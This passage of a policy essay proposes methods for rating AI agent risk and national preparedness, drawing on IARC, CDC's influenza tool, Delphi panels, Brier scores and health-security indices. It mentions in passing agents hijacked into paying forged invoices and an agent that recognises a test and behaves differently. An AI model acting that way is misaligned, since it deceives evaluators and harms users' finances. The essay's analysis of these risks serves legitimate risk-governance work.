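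The classification had large financial consequences. Hundreds of cancer patients sued Monsanto, which made the best-known glyphosate products, while the European Commission was deciding whether to renew glyphosate's approval. IARC said the agrochemical industry had led a coordinated campaign against it. Critics accused the agency of editing drafts to make glyphosate look worse, and of ignoring a study of more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators that found no link with lymphoma. IARC said its working group had made the changes during ordinary debate, with an observer from Monsanto in the room. The group had also considered the study's published results, but thought they didn't outweigh the other research because the follow-up had been short.

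The reply about the farm study is only partly convincing. A longer analysis of the same farmers in 2017 again found no link with lymphoma. IARC said it would be inappropriate to speculate about how one new study might change its experts' opinion. That is reasonable for a body that meets once and publishes, but a standing group would have to reconsider its assessment.

The dispute continues more than ten years later. Henderson reported in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the European Chemicals Agency had reviewed a newer study and kept its 2022 decision not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three preliminary analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for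 Biological Diversity, a campaign group. That December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) described scientific opinion as still divided.

A group that rates AI will face the same arguments. The pure substance corresponds to a base model, and the sprayed mixture to the product a company builds on it. A developer will prefer whichever test gives the milder result, so the group should state whether it rated the model or the product.

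IARC's rule of using only public data would be harder to adopt, because it would exclude most of what is known about the newest models. Whenever confidential data changes the result, the group could instead publish two ratings, one based on all the evidence and one based only on public evidence. Readers could then see how much the rating depends on evidence they can't check.

### The influenza tool

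CDC and outside specialists built the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool to assess influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. It gives each virus one score for emergence, the risk that the virus will become able to spread steadily from person to person, and another for impact, the risk of serious harm to public health if it does. According to CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*, the scores help officials decide which viruses need a vaccine first and where more research is needed.

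Experts from several US government departments score a virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, and each expert scores only the elements in their own field. CDC averages the scores for each element, multiplies each average by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A total below 4 counts as low risk, and 8 or above as high.

In June 2024, the experts scored A/Texas/37/2024, a bird flu virus taken from a person in Texas during an outbreak among dairy cattle. The scores and weights come from CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024).

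| Element | What the experts consider | Score | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | How often and how easily people catch it | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 0.1429 |
| Transmission in animal models | How well it spreads between laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 0.0336 |
| Receptor binding | Whether it attaches better to human or animal cells | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.0646 |
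| Population immunity | Whether people already have some protection | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 0.1929 |
| Infections in animals | Which animals catch it, and their contact with people | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.0100 |
| Genomic analysis | Genetic signs that it could infect people or make them ill | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.0479 |
| Antigenic relatedness | How closely existing vaccines match it | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.0846 |
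| Global distribution in animals | How widespread it is | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.0211 |
| Disease severity and pathogenesis | How ill it makes people and animals | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.2929 |
| Antiviral treatment options | Whether existing drugs should work | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.1096 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **5.79** | **6.12** |

The individual scores are more informative than the totals. This virus scored 5.79 overall, which is rated moderate. It scored 9.14 on immunity because hardly anyone has antibodies against it, but only 3 on receptor binding because it still attached mainly to the type of receptor found in birds. In ferrets, it spread through the air to four of six animals, which earlier viruses of its kind had not done in any animal model.

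CDC scored two related viruses the following year. A/California/147/2024 received 5.59 for emergence and 5.91 for impact, and A/Washington/239/2024 received 5.21 and 6.00, according to CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025). These differences are too small to rank the viruses. Each expert also gives the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague, and these ranges overlap for the two viruses. Where the experts differed widely on an element, CDC recalculated the totals with the lowest and the highest score, and both viruses stayed in the moderate band. An AI group could copy both checks with almost no extra work.

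CDC added that the results "validate the proactive, coordinated U.S. government response", but a virus's score doesn't measure how well a government has responded, and CDC was part of that response. A rating group should leave judgements about the response to someone else.

### Where the weights come from

CDC ranks the elements by importance and gives each rank a fixed weight. The weights follow a standard formula, in which n is the number of elements and k is an element's rank:

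w_k = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + ... + 1/n)

With ten elements, the top one gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10) / 10, or 0.2929, and the bottom one gets (1/10) / 10, or 0.0100. All ten of CDC's published weights match the formula to four decimal places.

Decision analysts call these rank-order centroid weights. They suit experts who can agree that hijacking matters more than the number of users, but not on whether it matters twice or five times as much. Many sets of weights fit any given ranking, and the formula averages them all. The ranking has a large effect on the result, because among ten elements, the top one counts 29 times as much as the bottom one.

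The same method works for an agent that acts online with a user's credentials. Suppose a group ranks four elements and gives them the following invented scores.

| Element, most important first | Score | Weight | Weight if the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily an outsider can hijack the agent | 8 | 0.521 | 0.0625 |
| How much harm one action can do | 7 | 0.271 | 0.146 |
| How often the agent departs from its instructions unprompted | 5 | 0.146 | 0.271 |
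| How many people use it | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.521 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.04** | **4.96** |

The agent's total drops by more than two points although nothing about the agent has changed. Both totals are still "moderate" on CDC's scale, but the agent's place in a ranking could change. A technology that scored 6 on every element would total 6.00 whatever the order of the elements, so it would rank below the agent under one order and above it under the other. Similarly, the Texas virus's emergence total could have been anywhere from about 4.5 to 7.2 depending on how CDC ordered its ten elements, and that whole range is moderate.

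A company that can't change its scores therefore has a reason to lobby over the order of the elements. The group should settle that order and publish its reasons before anyone scores a product. It should also publish the score for each element so that outsiders can recalculate the total with their own weights. If a plausible change in the order would make two neighbouring technologies swap places in the ranking, the group should report them as tied.

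Another weakness of a weighted total is that a high score on one element can make up for a low score on another. If nobody used the agent at all, its score for users would fall from 4 to 1, but its total would still be 6.85. Likelihood and severity shouldn't be added this way, because a harm that never happens does no damage, however severe it would be. CDC avoids the worst of this problem by scoring emergence and impact separately. An AI group should do the same and publish one score for how likely a harm is and another for how bad it would be.

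Some of CDC's elements also measure society's defences. Vaccine match and drug effectiveness against the virus make up 19 percent of the weight for impact. This does no harm because CDC's tool does not rate preparedness separately. But a group that rates both risk and preparedness would count the same defence twice if, for example, it lowered an agent's risk score because banks can reverse payments. The four elements in the example therefore leave out banks.

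### Structured expert judgement

People still assign the scores, and committees can produce poor ones. If the most senior member speaks first, others may adjust their figures or keep quiet. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear power. They strongly recommended the Delphi technique, which collects expert judgements and lets the experts take part remotely and anonymously. They also warned that such techniques are not enough without tests of dangerous capabilities.

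Most versions of structured judgement have the same basic steps:

1. The organisers write a question with one clear answer, such as how many of every 10,000 payments by agents will go to the wrong account in the next six months.
2. Each expert answers alone, with a best estimate and a range, and writes down the reasons.
3. Everyone sees all the answers and discusses why they differ. In a classic Delphi exercise the answers are anonymous and the experts exchange written comments, while other versions let them talk.
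4. Each expert answers again in private.
5. The organisers combine the second answers by a rule they chose beforehand, often the median.

Suppose five experts first answer 2, 3, 5, 6 and 40. In the discussion, they learn that the fifth counted every payment that customers disputed, including many that the agent had made correctly. They then answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean falls from 11.2 to 5.2, while the median stays at 5. These numbers are invented too, but this kind of misunderstanding is common, and a committee that only averaged the first answers would have missed it.

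The discussion is meant to expose mistakes and share information, not to push people towards agreement. The group should publish the spread of the second answers as well as the median, because an expert who still says 40 after hearing all the arguments may know something the others don't.

### Checking forecasts with the Brier score

Unlike a one-off panel, a standing group will still exist when its forecasts come due, so it can check their accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

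Suppose a member gives an 80 percent chance that a major bank will report a theft through a hijacked agent by June, and a 30 percent chance that a leading developer will withdraw an agent by then. If the theft happens and the withdrawal doesn't, the member's scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, which average 0.065. Someone who answered 50 percent to both questions would have scored 0.25.

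Two forecasts are very little evidence of a member's accuracy, so a group would need dozens before it gave some members' estimates more weight than others'. It should compare members only on the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others.

The score is also a poor measure of the skill that matters most for catastrophes, which is estimating small probabilities. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always says 1 percent will average a score of 0.0099 in the long run, and one who always says zero will average 0.0100. Centuries of data would hardly separate them. A good record on ordinary incidents is useful, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can judge the risk of rare disasters.

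### How well experts have forecast AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, held a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the two forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored.

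The institute's 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on other benchmarks as well. The experts' AI forecasts were somewhat more accurate. People who were more accurate on the near-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk, so the results don't show which group is right about the risk of catastrophe.

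Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), found a different kind of mistake, in which experts underestimated what AI could already do. The researchers asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030, but a model already on the market met that standard when the researchers arranged a test.

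The experts had misjudged AI's current abilities as well as its future ones, and test results corrected their error, which more discussion probably couldn't have done. A rating group should therefore give its members the latest test results before they estimate risks. Conditional questions are also worth asking in advance. The experts had already estimated how much the risk would rise if AI reached that level, so the estimate was available when the result came in.

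### Modelling risk step by step

Quantitative risk models divide a harm into steps and estimate each one, as engineers have long done for nuclear reactors. In December 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI published nine such models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind of attack, the researchers estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts in a Delphi exercise, and language models simulating additional experts, linked scores on hacking benchmarks to the steps in the risk models. Computer simulations then carried the uncertainty in each step through to the final result.

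The risk models indicated that attackers would generally become more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, for reasons that varied by attack. Linking a benchmark score to a real attack is still a matter of judgement, and the responses of language models imitating experts can't count as independent evidence. The greatest benefit of the risk models is that a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole estimate.

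In a hypothetical example, criminals send forged invoices to 100,000 agents with credentials. If 2 percent of the agents pay an average of $400 each, the loss is $800,000. The developer then improves the agent so that only 1 percent pay, but criminals start using AI to write the invoices and send 300,000, so the loss rises to $1.2 million. A safety test of the agent would measure the lower payment rate but not the increase in invoices.

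### Numbers or words

Some researchers think numerical estimates of AI risk do more harm than good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that a credible probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Insurers have records of millions of car crashes, and astronomers can calculate the paths of asteroids. Neither kind of evidence exists for human extinction through AI, so published estimates are personal opinions that look like measurements.

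Past frequencies are also a poor guide when AI systems or the people around them adapt. The criminals in the invoice example changed their behaviour in response to better AI, and an agent might recognise a test and behave differently. A score such as 7.04 may also look more exact than the judgements behind it, and companies may work on raising their score instead of making their products safer.

Verbal ratings have the same faults as numerical ones, but the faults are harder to see. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked them what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had agreed on the wording but not on the odds, and the officials who read the estimate had no way to know. Members of an AI group who all call a risk "high"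 could disagree just as widely.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against giving a single figure for the chance of catastrophe. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI similarly declined to give a probability for a severe loss of control. The argument is much weaker against estimating the rate of wrong payments, which banks can count every week. A rating group should give rates and ranges where such counts exist, and score its members' forecasts. For harms that have never happened, it would do better to grade the strength of the evidence, as IARC does, and publish each member's estimate beside the grade without averaging them.

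## Measuring how prepared society is

The risk score for an AI agent leaves out much of what happens after a harmful payment, such as whether the bank can get the money back, so a rating group needs a separate preparedness score. Researchers have only recently begun to design one for AI, but countries have graded their own readiness for epidemics for more than a decade, and COVID-19 let researchers check such grades.

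### Why the same technology can be tolerable in one country and not in another

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces the harm from an AI system through five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Rules for developers mostly govern what they create and who gets access to it. Societal adaptation covers the later stages and includes anything that reduces the expected damage once a given capability has spread to a given extent. A society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy its effects.

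Bernardi and colleagues illustrated this with spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The same categories apply to an AI agent that acts online with a user's credentials and may pay a forged invoice.

| | Spear phishing | Agent that may pay a forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff's names and contact details hard to find | Make it hard for criminals to open bank accounts under false names |
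| Defend | Train staff and flag suspicious emails | Check before paying that the account belongs to the named payee |
| Remedy | Keep some false documents on the server, so that stolen files are less useful | Recall the payment or refund the customer |

Suppose criminals trick the same agent into attempting 1,000 payments of $400 in each of two countries. Banks in the first country check the payee's name, which stops 600 of the payments, and recover half of the remaining money, so customers lose $80,000. Banks in the second check nothing and recover 5 percent, so customers lose $380,000. A regulator could reasonably allow the agent in the first country but not in the second, even though it behaved identically in both.

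This reasoning works best when the harm stays in the country that accepted the risk. A government with large vaccine stockpiles can't decide on its neighbours' behalf that a model skilled in virology is safe to release. For technologies that could be used to start an epidemic or attack computers abroad, a working group should pay most attention to the least prepared countries that the harm could reach.

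Bernardi and colleagues gave two main reasons for relying more on adaptation. The first is that controls on developers become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The second is that controls block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses to discuss virology, for example, is less useful to medical students. But adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and a group can't assume that banks will adapt to a new kind of agent before its next release.

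### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure a country's preparedness for advanced AI. The method comes from disaster research, where analysts define the qualities that help a society withstand a shock and then choose measurable indicators of those qualities.

The framework's three parts are background vulnerability, coping capacity just after a shock, and adaptive capacity over the longer term. Gandhi and colleagues suggested indicators for two kinds of threat.

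| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; number and severity of past attacks | Hospital beds; population health and density; presence of terrorist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Teams that track and respond to incidents; number of security professionals; how widely people install software fixes | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained responders; disease surveillance |
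| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for infrastructure; AI tools that find and repair flaws | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning; AI tools that detect outbreaks |

Measures of vulnerability to both threats include national income, the state's ability to govern, democracy and peace. Adaptive capacity includes what some researchers call transformative capacity, the ability to change a system permanently, for example through AI tools that give defenders a lasting advantage over attackers.

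Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, is a background condition that makes a city more vulnerable, but it also limits the city's ability to respond to an attack. Gandhi and colleagues considered separating the two by defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, but they thought this would be too hard to measure. A group that adopts the framework should assign each indicator to only one part, or it will count some strengths twice.

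The lack of measures for AI agents is a more serious gap. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for autonomy and loss of control, but found that researchers hadn't yet defined these risks well enough to measure a society's readiness for them. A group could start with narrower harms, such as theft through agents that act with a user's credentials. It could measure vulnerability by how many people let an agent pay from their main account, and how many of them couldn't cover a month's bills if they lost the balance. It could measure coping capacity by how quickly banks freeze a thief's account and what share of the stolen money they recover. Adaptive capacity would include laws on who must refund the customer, and work on ways for banks to recognise payments made by agents.

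### A trial in Australia

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data. They found that the country could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening and training for chemical and biological threats, its government's cybersecurity, and its cyber workforce.

Some of the indicators conflicted. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, placed Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, yet only 15 percent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. In a survey, 30.5 percent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyber incidents, compared with an average of about 19.5 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A working group that relied on the index alone would have missed both problems.

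Other indicators were only loosely connected to what they were meant to measure. The trial used the 1.8 million software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most developers don't work in security. Evidence on chemical and biological training included a survey of six hospitals in Queensland, two of which had held such training in the past year.

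The main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had neither defined adequate preparedness nor collected comparable data from other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia was ready. Many of their sources were rankings, which made the problem worse. For example, Australia had the second-best score in the world on safeguards for research that could be misused, but that score was only 50 percent, and the country didn't require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale. Its high rank could be mistaken for good preparedness when most countries seem to be badly prepared.

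A rating group could use a fixed result that people need as its baseline, so that any country could compare itself with it without knowing how the others had done. For AI agents that make payments, the group might count a country as coping adequately if its banks freeze a thief's account within an hour of a report and recover 80 percent of the money, though these figures are only examples.

### Companies that deploy agents

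The companies that sell AI agents also affect how well society copes with those agents. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* to ask how a company's decisions about agents add to society's vulnerability or its capacity to respond. They searched AI governance documents from 201 companies to learn what these documents usually cover. They drew most of their 16 indicators from a University of California, Berkeley list of recommended safeguards for agents.

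They then tested the indicators on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched these for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and assigned 142 of them to the indicators.

| Part | Indicators | Main findings for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reach of deployment; autonomy given to agents; describing agents as if they were people; limits on use | Plans for wide use and growing autonomy; talk of "digital workers"; many critical uses trigger an internal review, not a ban |
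| Coping capacity | Rapid intervention; logging of behaviour; human review of high-risk decisions; repair of errors | Strong on logging; unclear which decisions require a person; no commitment to compensate people harmed by agents |
| Adaptive capacity | Verified identity for each agent; disclosure of incidents; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; capability tests; outside testing | Strong on identity and capability tests; thin on disclosing incidents; no evidence of rewards for finding flaws in agents |
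| Transformative capacity, within adaptive | Defensive AI tools for others; controls that customers can manage | Strong on both, though the customer controls may not change society in a lasting way |

Coverage was best for safeguards Microsoft could also sell, such as security software, and weakest for commitments that might cost the company money or restrict its products. Simons and colleagues expect a similar pattern at other companies with similar incentives, but evidence from one company can't establish that.

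The number of passages is a poor guide to protection. Risk thresholds had the most, with 25, yet Microsoft doesn't rule out deploying a model that reaches its critical level. Such a model goes through "further review and mitigations." The 15 passages on repairing errors generally used "remediation" in the cybersecurity sense of fixing a weakness, not making up for a customer's loss. A group that scored companies by counting passages would reward those that write the most.

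A second reader should also check the assessment. Simons and colleagues wrote that the documents did not discuss rapid intervention, but their table of evidence lists two examples under that heading, including checks that can stop an agent's risky action while it is running. They may have meant only that Microsoft had not committed to an emergency shutdown. They recommended that future studies test whether independent readers assign passages to the same indicators.

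Public documents also can't show whether a company follows the practices it describes, or whether it has others it hasn't described. A rating group could turn the 16 indicators into questions and ask the company to demonstrate each answer. For an agent with bank access, for example, an inspector could start a test payment, tell the company to stop the agent, and time how long that takes.

### Whether preparedness scores predict anything

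No real disaster has tested either version of the framework, but one has tested a similar score for epidemics. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain came second. Within months, both had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls in the world.

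In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared countries' scores with COVID-19 deaths reported by 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After adjustment for other differences between countries, the index no longer predicted deaths, but the share of people aged 65 or over did. Each extra percentage point in that share went with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

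The early comparisons were misleading partly because well-prepared countries tend to be rich, with older populations and more complete death counts. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had recorded about 75 percent of their estimated COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent, according to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024). Better laboratories and records could therefore make a country look worse.

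The correlation between preparedness scores and death rates also depended on when it was measured. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.52 across major EU countries and Britain early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both age and under-reporting in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. For each country, they calculated this ratio:

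ratio = excess deaths / sum over all age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

The formula's denominator is the number of deaths a country would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age. Before this age correction, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was a negligible 0.11. After it, the correlation was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The correlation remained when the researchers controlled for national income.

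The 2024 study covered the first 300 days of the outbreak in each country, before vaccines were widely available. A 10 percent higher score was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths. After the researchers corrected for under-reporting, it was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths. After they also corrected for age, it was associated with 10 percent fewer, though the margin of error just included no difference.

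There are good reasons for caution. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the differences between countries. The 2023 result disappeared when the researchers used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as the GHS Index website notes, so they were helping to test their own organisation's index. The main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, which its makers compiled during the pandemic, with the 2019 edition as a check.

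*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) corrected for age and under-reporting across 177 countries and still found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and outcomes up to September 2021. It examined infections separately from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for factors such as obesity, smoking and air pollution. These choices may partly explain why its result differs from that of the 2023 study, since both used estimates from the same institute.

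Trust was more strongly associated with infection rates in the study than preparedness was. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented about 40 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented about 13 percent.

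The index may also have measured wealth and good government more than specific preparations. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries and found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. An early study of the mostly rich OECD countries, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, had also reached a negative result.

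The details of the 2023 study fit this explanation. The correlation with the death ratio was −0.60 for government effectiveness, but only −0.12 for practising emergency plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. These weak correlations don't prove that emergency plans are useless, because what officials do may differ from the plan on paper, and political leaders can ignore a good plan.

The evidence suggests that an index can separate broadly capable countries from weak ones but can't reliably rank similar countries. A group that rates preparedness for AI should therefore test its score among countries with similar incomes. It could test a score for payment agents much faster than health researchers could test theirs, because banks count stolen and recovered money every month. Within a year, the group could learn whether countries with higher scores lose less per agent payment. If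 they don't, it should change the indicators.

### Adding outside assessors

Countries may overrate their own preparedness. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) describes how WHO teams visited countries that had reported on their own readiness during the West African Ebola epidemic. In the eastern Mediterranean region, 84 percent of the countries assessed had reported emergency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but the teams found such plans in only 30 percent. All had reported committees linking the relevant ministries, but the teams found them in only a quarter.

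In 2016, the WHO introduced Joint External Evaluations, which are voluntary. A country first scores itself in 19 areas, such as laboratories, food safety and risk communication. Between 8 and 12 outside experts then spend about a week there, questioning officials and visiting sites. The country and the experts agree on scores and on three to five priorities in each area, and the report is public. The experts are not nationals of the country they assess, according to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*.

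*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 of these evaluations with the scores that the same countries gave themselves in the same year. The countries' own scores were on average 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. The gap was widest for countries in the middle of the scale, perhaps because the condition of very weak and very strong countries is harder to dispute.

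The average gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 6 in 2022–23. The WHO had rewritten both questionnaires in the meantime to make their questions more similar, which probably helped. But different countries took part in each period, and the latest period had only 22 evaluations. The researchers also worked for the WHO, which runs both systems.

Outside assessors can establish whether a plan exists, but the plan may still not work. Haider and colleagues found that scores from these evaluations predicted early COVID-19 deaths no better than the Global Health Security Index did. The WHO designed the evaluations to help each country track its own progress, not to compare countries. It also recommends simulation exercises and reviews after real emergencies.

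An AI group could combine the visit and the exercise. A country would first describe how its banks handle fraud by hijacked AI agents. Outside experts would then send test payments to accounts they control, report them as stolen, and record how much money came back and how quickly. Because visits are voluntary, the group would also have to rate countries that refuse one. More than 100 countries had completed a health evaluation by 2021, but most were low- or middle-income. For countries that refuse a visit, the group could publish a provisional rating from public data and state that nobody had checked it on site.

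### Combining the parts into one score

Suppose a group rates a hypothetical country's preparedness for AI agents that act with a user's credentials, on a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. Few households give agents access to their savings, so the country gets 8 for low vulnerability. Its banks take days to answer fraud reports and can't recall instant payments, so it gets 2 for coping capacity. The country gets 8 for adaptive capacity because parliament has passed a law requiring banks to check payees' names starting in three years.

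The arithmetic mean is (8 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 6.0. The geometric mean, the cube root of the scores' product, is ∛(8 × 2 × 8) = 5.04. It is lower because the scores are uneven.

| Scores for vulnerability, coping and adaptive capacity | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 8 | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| 8, 3, 8 | 6.33 | 5.77 |
| 8, 2, 9 | 6.33 | 5.24 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

With the arithmetic mean, the government raises its score as much by improving its excellent long-term plans as by improving its terrible fraud response. With the geometric mean, one more point for coping raises the score by 0.73, while one more for adaptive capacity raises it by only 0.20. The UN's Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010, partly so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health.

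Strength in one part should offset weakness in another only if it can do the same job in time. Low vulnerability can partly make up for slow banks, because they do less damage if few people let agents use their savings. Adaptive capacity works too slowly to do this, since a law that takes effect in three years won't return money stolen this week. The country's 8 for adaptive capacity is a reason to expect a better rating later, but the group should give it little weight when judging whether the agent is tolerable now.

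The same test applies to the indicators within each part. A payee check and a 24-hour delay can both stop a forged payment, so a bank that is very good at one has less need of the other. But to recover stolen money, the customer must report the theft and the bank must recall the payment. If customers report 90 percent of thefts in time but banks can recall only 10 percent of the money reported, the country recovers 9 percent. Averaging the two figures would give 50 percent, which is far too high. A group should multiply such steps where it has real rates, and use the weakest step's score where it doesn't.

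Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia a total score or overall label, although they said the framework could produce either. This was sensible because they had no baseline. A group that has to compare dozens of technologies will probably need a single number, and the geometric mean is the better choice for preparedness. The group should publish the component scores beside the total, as with the risk score.

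### Who carries the burden

Critics could object that measuring preparedness excuses the companies that create the danger, a concern Simons and colleagues raised themselves. They wrote that talk of resilience may suggest that a technology is inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it. They also observed that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. Two of the four people who wrote the original framework were working at GitHub and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, when they contributed to it.

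Simons and colleagues replied that resilience has a more precise meaning in social science, where it includes a community's power to change its institutions as well as endure shocks. Their version of the framework also covers the conduct of companies that deploy agents. Bernardi and colleagues presented adaptation as an addition to limits on AI systems. They recommend that companies release new models in stages so that others have time to prepare.

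These replies show that preparedness and regulation are compatible, but defining preparedness carefully doesn't settle who should pay for it. If a bank spends millions on checks because AI agents keep paying forged invoices, it is covering a cost that the agents' developers helped to create. Gandhi and colleagues suggested that a model with some hacking ability might need less attention in a country with strong cyber defences. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means public spending on cyber defence could make it easier for a company to sell a riskier product.

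The objection justifies tracking costs, but not leaving preparedness unmeasured, since customers of unprepared banks would lose their money either way. Alongside its preparedness score, a group could list who pays for each defence: the developer, the company that deploys the agent, the bank, the taxpayer or the customer.

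## Deciding which technologies carry unacceptable risk

AI agents that pay their users' bills now have a risk score of 7.04 and a preparedness score of 5.04. A government can't decide whether to allow these agents from the scores alone. Experts can estimate how often the agents pay thieves and how much of that money banks recover, but whether the convenience justifies the remaining losses is a value judgement.

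### Who decides how much is too much

For *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, published by the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In these industries, regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove they stay within it. Regulators can choose that level in different ways. Britain's Health and Safety Executive added up the risks of everyday activities such as driving and used them as a benchmark for nuclear plants. The US nuclear regulator compares the risk to a plant's neighbours with the risks of other ways of producing energy. A plant could pass one test and fail the other even if everyone agreed on how dangerous it was.

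AI companies set most of their own limits. Behrens and Özcan compared two companies' safety policies as they stood in late 2024, using the case of a model that could help a science student make a pathogen. Anthropic had promised to stop developing such a model, while OpenAI had promised only not to release it. The danger is the same, so the policies differ in how much of it each company would tolerate. Companies also earn money from products that may harm other people, which is a good reason not to leave this judgement to companies.

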